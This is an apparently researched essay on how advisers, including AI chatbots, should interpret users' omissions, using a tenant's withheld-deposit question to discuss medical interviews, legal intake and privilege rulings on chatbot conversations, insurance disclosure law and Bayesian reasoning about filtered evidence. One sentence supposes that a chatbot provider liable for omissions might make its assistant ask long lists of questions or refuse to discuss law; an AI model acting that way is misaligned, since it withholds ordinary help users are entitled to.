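Doctors also gather collateral information, which comes from someone or something other than the patient. A relative may have seen the empty packet or noticed that the patient has become confused. Relatives can also be wrong or have interests of their own, and what they say may be hard to use. The researcher in South Africa knew of the grandmother's suspicion but, having heard it in confidence, did not ask the girl about it. An adviser with such information can know which subject to give the user a chance to bring up, but still lack permission to raise it.

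Hospitals have a procedure called medication reconciliation, in which staff compare what the patient reports taking with prescriptions, pharmacy records and medicine boxes, and ask about anything that doesn't match. This helps with people who can't name their medicines, such as some participants in the study by Allen and colleagues. Interviewers in that study showed photographs of common over-the-counter and traditional remedies. Participants in the South African trial had reported 17 treatments when asked the general question and another 23 with the checklist, and they reported four more in the interviews. Records can also mislead, since a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the pills, and a remedy bought at a market may leave no record.

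### What a chatbot can copy

A chatbot can copy nearly all of the interview, and the Fitbit experiment by Breda and colleagues suggests this is worth doing. Written questions can also draw out concerns that people find hard to raise. In *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, patients in England filled in an online form before seeing their general practitioner. The form worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had hidden worries about the consultation.

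For deposit disputes, a routine list of questions could cover just rent, notice, damage and cleaning. An assistant can truthfully tell a tenant that it asks everyone these questions only if it does, rather than asking only tenants whose stories seem to lack detail. If it does ask everyone, the question about unpaid rent implies nothing about her in particular.

Text conversations lose some of what a doctor learns during an interview. In the emergency department videos, about a third of patients who denied self-harm in answer to a question that invited a no showed several signs of disengagement, such as looking away or speaking more quietly. These signs don't appear in a typed "no". A chatbot also can't ask a partner to step outside. It can ask whether the user is able to answer privately, but it can't see who is reading over their shoulder or who else uses the phone, and it can't promise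 confidentiality as a doctor can.

A chatbot cannot examine a patient. In *Yellow Granular Material in Hair*, doctors in Japan treated a woman who was too drowsy to give a history. They noticed bright yellow granules in her hair and suspected she had taken a cold medicine containing paracetamol, and a blood test confirmed a raised level of the drug. A chatbot would have known about the granules only if someone had mentioned them or sent a photograph.

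A chatbot can ask for the check routinely. It can ask every tenant for the rent account or the landlord's list of deductions, just as a doctor orders a pregnancy test without questioning the patient's honesty. If only a hospital can do the check, the chatbot has to send the user there. Someone who has taken an overdose and says it included no paracetamol needs emergency care anyway, and the chatbot should not treat that answer as a reason to wait at home.

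## How do lawyers treat a client's version of the facts?

Lawyers have no equivalent of a doctor's blood test for checking what happened between a tenant and her landlord, but they can often predict how the other side will attack their client's account. They spend much of the first interview, which they call intake, preparing for that attack.

Intake usually starts with the client telling the story in her own words, which lawyers don't expect to contain everything they need. Lou and Shin describe a 2022 experiment in which laypeople and trained lawyers wrote claims for a mock online court, working from the same facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the legally important details. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, also rated the laypeople's claims lower, though there were exceptions in both groups. In a 2011 survey, chief judges and clerks of American federal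 courts described similar problems in documents from people without lawyers, including missing facts and important facts buried in a long narrative.

The lawyer then turns the story into a timeline, which makes gaps easier to notice. For the tenant, it would include the start of the tenancy, each rent payment, the notice, the day she left and every message from the landlord since. If the last rent payment is in March and she moved out on 30 April, the lawyer can ask about April without having suspected anything beforehand.

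Documents come next. The lawyer compares the tenancy agreement, bank statements and letters with the timeline, and asks about any differences.

Finally, the lawyer tests the account, often by asking what the other side will say. The tenant might reply, "He'll say I owe him for April, but that was supposed to come out of the deposit." She has disclosed the decisive fact by reporting the landlord's complaint, which is easier than confessing to a debt. The question also works if she thinks the debt is irrelevant, as long as she expects the landlord to mention it. It won't help if neither of them has noticed the debt yet.

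A client who hears the law before telling her story may fit the story to it. In the novel *Anatomy of a Murder*, a defence lawyer explains the possible defences to a murder charge before letting his client describe his state of mind, and the client then gives an account that fits one of those defences.

### What confidentiality buys

A client has more reason to answer these questions if the answers can't be used against her. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a client or her lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading explanation of why in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). After learning of questionable payments to foreign officials, a drug company's lawyers sent a confidential questionnaire to all the company's foreign managers, then interviewed those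 managers and about 33 other people. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes.

A lower court had held that the attorney-client privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the employees who know what happened are often more junior. It held that the privilege protects what a client tells the lawyer as well as the lawyer's advice, since a lawyer needs the facts to give sound advice. On this view, the first step in any legal problem is to find out the facts and identify which ones are legally relevant. The lawyer makes that selection, so the client needs to feel safe sharing more facts than the lawyer will use.

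Privilege protects the conversation between a client and her lawyer, but not the facts they discuss. If the landlord's lawyer asks the tenant under oath whether she paid April's rent, she can't use her discussions with her own lawyer as a reason not to answer. The privilege also doesn't cover a request for help with a future crime or fraud. Confidentiality removes some of a client's reasons for withholding facts, but she may still hold back because a lawyer who knows that a story is false can't present it to a court as true.

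### Chatbot conversations in American courts

People who describe their legal problems to a chatbot may assume that they have similar protection. In the first American ruling on the question, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled against the user. Heppner, a businessman, knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud and had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. Rakoff considered about 31 documents recording these exchanges, which the FBI had seized when it arrested Heppner.

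Rakoff held that the privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed and might disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner had also not used Claude to get legal advice in the sense the privilege requires. Rakoff thought this last point was a closer call, and suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, since Claude might then have counted as something like their agent. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had also given up the privilege in any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed in.

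Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, a separate rule that keeps the other side from obtaining material prepared for a lawsuit. This argument failed because he had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Other courts have been more willing to protect users' AI materials as work product, especially when the users had no lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He reasoned that sharing something with a third party gives up the protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*). He did not decide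 whether attorney-client privilege applied, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

The next month, a Colorado judge agreed in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). She pointed out that a person without a lawyer is both the party and the advocate, so Heppner's problem, that he had acted apart from his lawyer, cannot arise. She also observed that chatbots are designed to invite candid disclosure, and that people often confide in them without understanding what happens to the information. In her view, a company storing the conversation does not remove every expectation of privacy.

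*AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) reports that in June a New York state court cancelled a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over the prompts of a man defending himself without a lawyer. The same month, a Texas judge read the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman whose company was suing another. The judge let the company keep most of them private but ordered it to produce a handful of pages, according to the National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. So the protection can also cover people who have a lawyer.

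The most recent ruling in Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) came from a federal court in Florida on October 21. The court ruled that using an AI platform does not forfeit work-product protection, even without a lawyer's direction, but that a party cannot claim protection for all its AI conversations at once. It has to show that each document was prepared in anticipation of litigation.

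Even if the tenant lives in the United States, she can't count on all her conversations being protected. A conversation in which she plans her claim might qualify, but one from the week she moved out, when she was only wondering whether to skip the last month's rent, probably would not, though it might be more damaging. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is little better than none, because people have to be able to predict whether their conversations will be protected. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide.

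It is less clear that the rulings make users more secretive. Users who have never heard of them can't be put off by them, and if Dominguez Braswell is right, many people talk freely without thinking about a court. The lack of protection still puts these people at risk. An assistant that asks good intake questions will draw out more admissions and keep a record of them.

The danger is small for some decisive facts. The landlord already knows that April's rent is missing, so the tenant reveals little by telling an assistant. She may reveal much more by explaining that she never intended to pay. An assistant can usually learn what it needs by asking whether she owed rent, without asking why. It should also be careful about requesting documents. Dominguez Braswell also barred the parties in her case from putting confidential material into mainstream tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so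 an assistant that asks someone in a lawsuit to upload the whole file could be asking that person to break a court order.

### When a lawyer has to ask

Lawyers normally take their clients at their word. They don't have to investigate every statement before giving advice, and clients could hardly afford it if they did. But there are limits on how incurious a lawyer may be.

Lawyers face the strictest limit on accepting a client's version of the facts when crime or fraud may be involved. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) interprets a model rule that forbids lawyers to assist conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. A lawyer can't escape the rule by avoiding the facts, because wilful blindness can count as knowledge. If the facts a lawyer already has establish a "high probability" that a client wants help with a crime or fraud, the lawyer must inquire further.

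The opinion deals with matters outside litigation, and money laundering is a main concern. Most users of an AI adviser fall far below this threshold, including a tenant who doesn't mention her rent, but the assistant still has reason to ask her about it. LexBlog's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion on Lawyers as Gatekeepers for Client Criminality* (2020) quotes a passage in which the opinion adds that other rules may require questions even when the lawyer has too little information to count as knowing anything. One purpose the opinion gives for these questions is to advance the client's legitimate interest. The official commentary on the Association's model rule on competence also treats inquiry into the facts as part of handling a case competently. A lawyer who advised on a deposit without asking about rent would be doing the job badly, even if the client seemed honest.

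Clients may confuse these two reasons for asking. Washington Lawyer (2020), the magazine of the District of Columbia Bar, suggests that a lawyer can truthfully tell a client that questions about who is behind a deal and where the money came from are meant to protect the client from liability, not to accuse the client.

A rule for tax advisers fits ordinary omissions better. Section 10.34 of Circular 230, the US Treasury's rules for people who practise before the tax authorities, generally allows an adviser on a tax return to rely in good faith on what the client says without verifying it. But the adviser may not ignore the implications of what the client has said or what the adviser already knows, and must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with another important fact.

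Suppose a client claims that he uses his car only for work, but mentions that it is the only car in a household with three children. He may have an explanation, but the adviser can't simply enter the claim on his tax return. Under the rule, the adviser must judge whether the account, as it stands, would satisfy someone who understands tax, not how likely the client is to be lying.

Section 10.37, which covers written tax advice, goes further. The adviser must make reasonable efforts to find out the relevant facts and may not base the advice on unreasonable assumptions. The adviser also may not rely on a client's statement that the adviser knows, or should know, is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent.

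Neither section applies to a dispute about a deposit, but the word "incomplete" is useful there. The tenant's message doesn't contradict itself or sound evasive, and a layperson might find it complete. But anyone who knows that landlords can keep deposits for unpaid rent would see that something is missing, and a language model that can state that rule has enough information to notice the gap. Under a standard like the Treasury's, the adviser's knowledge of the law would create a duty to ask, even without any sign of dishonesty.

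### Advice on assumed facts

When a lawyer can't check a fact, or the client doesn't want to pay for the check, the lawyer can give an opinion based on stated assumptions. When a company borrows money, for example, its lawyers may write to the bank that the loan agreement binds the company, assuming that the signatures are genuine and that the copies they read match the originals. If a signature turns out to be forged, the bank generally can't complain that the opinion was wrong, because the lawyers never gave an opinion about the signature.

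An opinion of this kind gives a confident conclusion based on the stated facts and, unlike the assistant's reply to the tenant, lists its assumptions. Lawyers should not rely on an assumption they know to be false, and an assumption that quietly settles the main issue would make the opinion worthless to the person who asked for it. An assistant that told the tenant "assuming the landlord has no valid ground for keeping the money, you should get it back" would have stated its assumption but told her almost nothing.

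In the United States, a defendant can sometimes answer a charge that requires bad intent with the advice-of-counsel defence. He must show that he gave his lawyer all the material facts and relied in good faith on the lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court described the defence in much these terms in *Williamson v. United States* in 1908. The disclosure requirement makes sense because a client could otherwise get approval for almost anything by choosing what to tell the lawyer.

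Both practices place the risk of an omission on the client. If she leaves out a material fact, the opinion does not cover her real situation and the defence is likely to fail. This can seem harsh if she had no idea the fact was material. American tax regulations are less strict when a taxpayer relies on professional advice to avoid a penalty. The advice doesn't protect her if she failed to disclose a fact she knew, or reasonably should have known, was relevant, but an omission doesn't count against her in the same way if she could not have been expected to see the fact's relevance.

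These clients have also had a lawyer's help, and someone has normally interviewed them, asked for documents and told them which assumptions the advice depends on. A client who still leaves something out has had several chances to mention it. Lou and Shin cite an estimate that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, and a finding that 98 per cent of tenants in New York eviction cases had none in 2013. If those tenants turn to a chatbot that doesn't ask questions, they bear a client's share of the risk without the interview that makes it tolerable.

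### When nobody asked

British insurance law used to place this risk on the customer. Under the old rule, which went back to the Marine Insurance Act 1906 and applied to insurance generally, people buying a policy had to volunteer every fact they knew that would influence a prudent insurer, even if the insurer had not asked. If a customer left out an old illness because the form did not ask about it and she thought it unimportant, the insurer was entitled to treat the policy as if it had never existed, even after she had made a claim.

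The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, in force since April 2013, ended consumers' duty to volunteer material facts to insurers. Consumers must now take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. In practice, the insurer has to ask about what it wants to know, and the consumer has to take care in answering.

Under the Act, whether a consumer took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. If the insurer asked a clear and specific question, the law presumes that the consumer knew the subject was relevant, unless she shows otherwise. By asking a good question, the insurer therefore both requests a fact and tells the customer that it matters. The tenant who saw no connection between her rent and her deposit needed to be told that too.

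The Act also separates careless answers from deliberate or reckless ones. If an insurer can show that a misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, and that it would otherwise have refused the policy or offered different terms, it can avoid the policy and refuse every claim. If the answer was careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. An insurer that charged £300 but would have charged £400 can pay three-quarters of a claim, so a customer with an £8,000 loss receives £6,000. If the customer took reasonable care but still gave a wrong answer, the insurer has no remedy and must pay in full.

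Parliament did not extend this approach to businesses, which must still make a "fair presentation" of the risk under the Insurance Act 2015. That includes volunteering material facts they know or ought to know. A company buying insurance for a factory often has a broker and some idea of what insurers look for. Together, the two Acts sensibly suggest that the duty to raise a fact should depend on who can be expected to know that it matters.

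By that principle, the assistant should ask the tenant about unpaid rent first. She knows she owed rent but may not know that it matters, and she would have to learn some housing law to find out. The assistant already knows that it matters and can ask about it in one sentence. If it never asks, it has little basis for blaming her. If it asks, "Did you owe any rent on the day you left?", and she writes "no" knowing that she did, the responsibility shifts to her. A vague invitation to add anything else relevant should shift much less of it, even though doctors find such invitations useful for drawing out further concerns.

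The tenant who left without proper notice is harder to classify, because she would answer "no" in good faith and be wrong. Neither she nor the assistant has been careless, unless the assistant could easily have asked for something she was better able to report, such as the date she gave notice.

The comparison with insurance has weaknesses. An insurer sells a few products and can write a form for each, while a general assistant may be asked about deposits, then a rash, then a will, and can't have a tested form for everything. The insurer also collects a premium and pays the claim itself, so the Act can put the risk on it by making it pay. When a chatbot's advice fails, the user bears the loss unless another rule shifts it. The rules described here govern lawyers, tax advisers and insurers, so they don't settle whether a chatbot's provider should compensate the user. A provider that had to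 pay for every omission might also ask a long list of questions before answering anything, or refuse to discuss the law.

A general disclaimer, though true, doesn't tell the tenant that the answer depends on her rent, even if she has read it many times. When prosecutors in the Heppner case asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, for example, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

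Developers can apply the principle without waiting for a court, by deciding which errors count as the assistant's fault when they review its answers. Suppose the assistant gives a tenant a confident answer about the deposit, and the tenant turns out to owe a month's rent. The error would count as the assistant's fault if it neither asked about rent nor stated its assumption, but not if it asked clearly and the tenant replied falsely. To be well calibrated, the assistant still has to allow for some false replies in its overall confidence, even though the resulting errors aren't its fault.

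## What does a user's silence tell the adviser?

Before the assistant asks the tenant anything, all it knows about her rent is that she hasn't mentioned it. Her silence is evidence about whether she owes rent, because tenants who owe it may be more or less likely to bring it up than tenants who don't. An adviser should therefore draw inferences from what she chose to mention, as well as from what she said about it.

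Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, can express this directly. Let *D* mean that the tenant owes rent and let *m* be the message she sent. With the vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is:

P(*D* | she sent *m*) = P(she sends *m* | *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ P(she sends *m*)

It is easier to use with odds:

odds of *D* after the message = odds of *D* before it × P(she sends *m* | *D*) ÷ P(she sends *m* | not *D*)

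The ratio at the end compares how often tenants who owe rent send such a message with how often other tenants do. An adviser who knows all of housing law may still not know this ratio, because it depends on people's habits. If both groups send such messages equally often, the ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence of whether the tenant owes rent.

### Three heads out of ten flips

Even when everything in it is true, a user's account is usually filtered evidence, meaning true statements selected by someone who could leave others out. *Filtered Evidence*, a page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the term more narrowly as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The broader definition suits advice better because a user may leave out facts just because they seem dull.

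*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. The listener thinks heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the reporter picked those flips.

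Davis (2019) works out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the reporter chose those three flips before seeing how they landed, the listener can take the report at face value. Each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads (about 89 per cent). But if the reporter names every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. There are then four more tails than heads, so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, that the coin favours tails, and the probability that it favours heads is only about 6 per cent.

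A reporter who wants the listener to believe the coin favours heads might instead report three randomly chosen heads whenever the ten flips include at least three. The listener then learns only that there were at least three heads. That happens 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 per cent of the time with one that favours tails, so the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

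In the Monty Hall puzzle, whether to switch doors also depends on how the host decides which door to open. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to show nothing behind it. If he always opens an unpicked door with no prize behind it, she should switch to door 3, which now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If he would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay with door 1.

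Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that a listener can safely take a true statement at face value only if the chance of hearing it is the same in every situation in which it would be true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". The reporter who had settled on three flips in advance meets it, because she would have made the same report after any of the 128 sequences of ten flips in which the fourth, sixth and ninth are heads. The reporter who names every head doesn't meet it, because she would have made that report after only one of those sequences.

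Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely, and that sometimes no truthful speaker could meet it. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and reveals only that the result is between one and four, or only that it is between three and six. After a three or a four, she could truthfully say either. If she picks at random in those cases, a listener who hears "between one and four" should think a one twice as likely as a three, because she would always say this after a one but only half the time after a three.

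### A thousand tenants

The same calculation works for the tenant, here with invented figures. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about a withheld deposit, and 200 of them (20 per cent) owe rent. Of those 200, 140 (70 per cent) don't mention rent. Of the other 800, 480 (60 per cent) don't mention it either. So 140 of the 620 silent tenants owe rent, which is about 23 per cent, only about three percentage points higher than the rate among all the tenants who asked.

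The adviser can infer little from a tenant's silence about her rent because most tenants, whether or not they have paid everything, are silent for the same reason. A tenant who has paid may see no more connection between her rent and her deposit than one who hasn't, so she doesn't think to mention that she is paid up.

The starting figure of 20 per cent has to be the share of tenants in arrears among those who ask about withheld deposits. Landlords presumably keep deposits more often when tenants owe them money, so her question is already some evidence that she is in arrears. The share among all tenants would probably be too low.

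Silence can mean much more when the speaker knows the fact and has every reason to mention it if it is favourable. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. Ratings fell among those who then read a reference from his mathematics teacher saying only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a personal tutor who met James once a term, and they raised ratings when they followed strong praise of his mathematics.

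Harris and colleagues explain this by treating "said nothing" as a possible response, alongside yes and no. Silence counts against a claim when the source is more likely to stay silent if the claim is false than if it is true. A teacher who thought James was good at mathematics would almost certainly have said so, but the tutor might have stayed silent through not knowing. Likewise, the tenant who left without proper notice doesn't know that she owes rent for the weeks afterwards, so her silence about that debt is no evidence of whether she owes it.

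A weak argument can rationally lower belief in the conclusion it supports. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long. A contestant sees all five and may show one to a judge. She wins if the judge decides that their average length is above five inches. A six-inch stick seems to support her because it is longer than five inches. But if she has shown her longest stick, the other four are no longer than six inches and the average is probably below five.

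Of the 723 people who played the judge, about two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence counted against the contestant. The rest saw the same kind of stick but did not expect contestants to show their strongest, and their average rating was 50.1.

Such drops in belief are sometimes irrational. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found in 2011 that weak support for a prediction made people think it less likely even after an experiment had ruled out the inference that stronger evidence must be missing, according to the abstract quoted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*. Before counting a user's silence against her, an adviser therefore needs a reason to think she would have said more if she could. The tenant wrote that she left the flat clean and undamaged.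 If she were listing every point in her favour, her failure to mention rent would be a bad sign, but more likely she mentioned the things she associates with deposits.

### Before and after a question

Suppose the assistant asks all 620 silent tenants whether they owed any rent on the day they left. Of the 140 who did, 25 per cent, or 35 people, deny it. Of the 480 who did not, 98 per cent, or about 470 people, say they owed nothing. So about 505 tenants deny owing rent, and 35 of them, or about 7 per cent, did owe it, which is less than a third of the share among all 620.

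Some tenants neither admit nor deny the debt when asked. Suppose that 15 per cent of the silent tenants who owe rent reply without answering the question, as do 2 per cent of those who don't. That makes 21 people who owe rent and about 10 who don't, so avoiding the question raises the chance that a tenant owes rent from 23 per cent to roughly 69. Her silence before the question had raised it only from 20 to 23 per cent.

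A clear question about rent removes the most common innocent explanations for the tenant's silence, that she didn't think of it or didn't know it mattered. If she owes nothing, she can easily say so. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a test item that relies on the same inference. Someone asks Betsy how Alex performed at a talent show, and Betsy replies that Danny's performance was excellent. The expected interpretation is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance. If nobody had asked about Alex, her praise of Danny would not suggest this.

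Silence may still have an innocent explanation. A user who gets three questions at once may answer two and forget the third. Users may also find a chatbot's question easier to skip than a person's, as Rogers and Carlsen's students did. If 10 per cent of the tenants who owe nothing ignored the question, rather than 2 per cent, the chance that a tenant who ignored it owed rent would fall from 69 per cent to about 30. The assistant should repeat the unanswered question, without any others, before drawing any conclusion.

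The adviser also has to judge whether the user has more to say. In a comment on his coin essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to a clever salesman argue that a box contains a diamond. The listener's confidence starts at 50 per cent, rises with each point, and drops sharply when the salesman says "Therefore...", because he evidently has no more points to make. A user's first message is rarely all they have to say. The tenant may expect the assistant to ask for whatever else it needs, as a doctor would.

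A denial is much weaker evidence when people are honestly mistaken. If most of the silent debtors had given too little notice and believed they were paid up, perhaps 80 per cent of them would deny owing rent. A denial would then lower the estimate only from 23 to 19 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to patients' denials of suicidal thoughts, which are weak evidence because people at risk often deny having them too.

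### When the adviser misjudges what people mention

Davis points out that filtered evidence never misleads a listener who knows how the reporter chooses what to report, but can badly mislead one who is wrong about this. If a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails. A reporter who lists only those tails can, without lying, persuade a listener who thinks the reporter is impartial that the coin nearly always lands tails.

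An adviser can also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into an omission. In each row of this table, 20 per cent of tenants owe rent, and only their habits differ.

| What tenants tend to do | Silent among those who owe rent | Silent among those who don't | Chance that a silent tenant owes rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few in either group think of mentioning rent | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| Those who are paid up nearly always say so | 90% | 10% | 69% |
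| Those who owe rent usually explain the debt | 20% | 60% | 8% |

If the adviser assumes the second row when the first is true, it will treat silent tenants as probable debtors, though more than three-quarters of them owe nothing. Assuming the third row when the second is true will lead it to reassure silent tenants when most of them are in debt. The correct row may also change if users learn how the adviser treats silence and adapt.

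Yudkowsky warns against using a speaker's selectiveness as an excuse to ignore arguments one dislikes. A selected statement can still be evidence. The tenant's claim that she left the flat clean makes a deduction for cleaning less likely, whatever she omitted about the rent. Davis suggests that speakers can partly remedy the problem by being open about their selection. For example, a user who writes "I'm only giving you my side for now" helps the adviser interpret what is missing.

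Statisticians face the same problem when a survey or medical study has blanks. *Regression with Missing Data* (2021) describes three cases, which go back to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a blank is unrelated to any of the values, as when a fault deletes part of some tenants' messages. Data are, confusingly, called missing at random if that chance depends only on things the statistician can see. For example, tenants who type on a phone might leave out more, and the assistant might know who is using one. Data are missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself. The silent tenants are a mild case of this, because those who owe rent leave out whether they owe it slightly more often than those who don't.

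According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that values were missing completely at random. Rubin showed that they could ignore the reasons for missing values under a weaker condition, called missing at random, but urged them to consider those reasons explicitly far more often. Researchers can't test that condition with the data they have, because they would need the missing values to do so.

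A company that runs an assistant has the same difficulty. It could read a million conversations about deposits without learning which of the silent tenants owed rent. To estimate the silence rates in the table, it would need the rent accounts of at least a sample of those tenants. The surveys by Levy and colleagues cover only one side of the comparison. They show how often people with a history of abuse or suicidal thoughts keep it from a clinician, but not how often people without such a history don't mention that they have none.

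Even with good data, a complete Bayesian treatment may be impossible. Demski's 2020 LessWrong post, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that it has problems even in principle. To update perfectly both on a statement and on the fact that the speaker made it, a listener has to know why she made it, which in the worst case means knowing everything she will say in future. Each assumption of the argument is compatible with the listener's hypotheses including a perfect description of the speaker, so Demski doesn't attribute the problem to a poor understanding of her.

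Grünwald and Halpern describe a more practical obstacle. In one of their examples, a lost soldier, Judy, radios her headquarters. Headquarters can't be sure where she is, but it tells her the odds on her exact position if she is in enemy territory. To interpret this message properly, she would need to know everything headquarters might have said and the circumstances in which it would have said each thing. She could hardly have listed these in advance, because she didn't know what kind of message to expect. An adviser reading free text has the same problem with every user, because it can't list in advance everything the user might write.

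The calculation for the thousand tenants sorts messages only by whether they mention rent, so the adviser needs two rates rather than a probability for every possible paragraph. This ignores other information, such as how detailed the rest of the story is, but someone could measure the two rates. Until someone does, the adviser can try several plausible pairs, as in the table, and see whether its next step would change. Even the lowest estimate, 8 per cent, justifies a one-sentence question about rent.

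### Do people and models allow for what is missing?

People often fail to allow for missing information even when they know what kind is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave students the background to six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments. The researchers repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both sides, and the arguments added no facts to the background everyone had.

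Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers should have been less sure, but they gave slightly narrower ranges for their predictions (10.4 votes compared with 11.1). They were no more accurate than students who read both sides, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The difference in confidence is small, though Brenner and colleagues found a similar one when actors delivered longer arguments on video.

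In the last experiment, half of the students had to say, before predicting, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This simple step cut the gap between the plaintiff's readers and the defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come mostly from not thinking about the other side, rather than from a low opinion of it. When asked, most also said that seeing both sides would make them more confident, but they hadn't applied that principle unprompted.

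Language models distinguish to some extent between a fact and someone's report of it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene, a conclusion about it, and then a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. That sentence came either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models' probabilities moved between 2 and 9 points less for the report. The test items record only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so we don't know how large the discount should have been. In several set-ups, the report also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often than the fact did. The speaker was anonymous and had no apparent motive, so the test can't show whether a model would infer a motive when a tenant mentions the cleaning but not the rent.

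*CausalGame* (2026) tests something closer to that. Language-model agents play games in which they try out designs and submit one, which then survives or fails. In some versions, the agents learn from a biased selection of observations. When the researchers balanced the selection, the survival rate rose from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent for agents that gathered observations step by step, and from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent for those that received them all at once. Even a perfect reasoner might do better with balanced observations, so failure to correct for selection doesn't explain the whole gap. But in the scenarios with the most bias, several agents did worse than simple strategies such as choosing a design at random.

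## Can an adviser make hiding facts unprofitable?

How an adviser treats silence may affect what users choose to mention. If a user gains nothing by leaving a fact out, she has less reason to do it. In 1981 two economists worked out an extreme version of this idea for sellers who know more than their customers. If customers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, every seller with better news will report it.

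In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many are inside. He can't lie, but he can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six". Grossman argues that a customer should assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by saying so.

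Suppose a product's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the seller can prove it for free. If buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, they offer a price based on a quality of 50. Every seller above 50 then does better by showing proof. The sellers who stay silent average 25, so buyers lower their offer, and everyone between 25 and 50 has a reason to speak. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and eventually only the seller at zero has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's buyers can work out the end point from the seller's motives, without having to learn it from experience.

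Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Both arguments make the strong assumptions that the seller can't lie, perhaps because buyers can check his claims afterwards at no cost, and that speaking is free. They also assume that the seller always wants buyers to think more highly of the product, whatever its true quality, and that buyers know this and know he has the information. Milgrom concedes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

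Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. If the tenant were arguing her case, a reader of her short message could likewise assume that her rent record was no better than the state of the flat.

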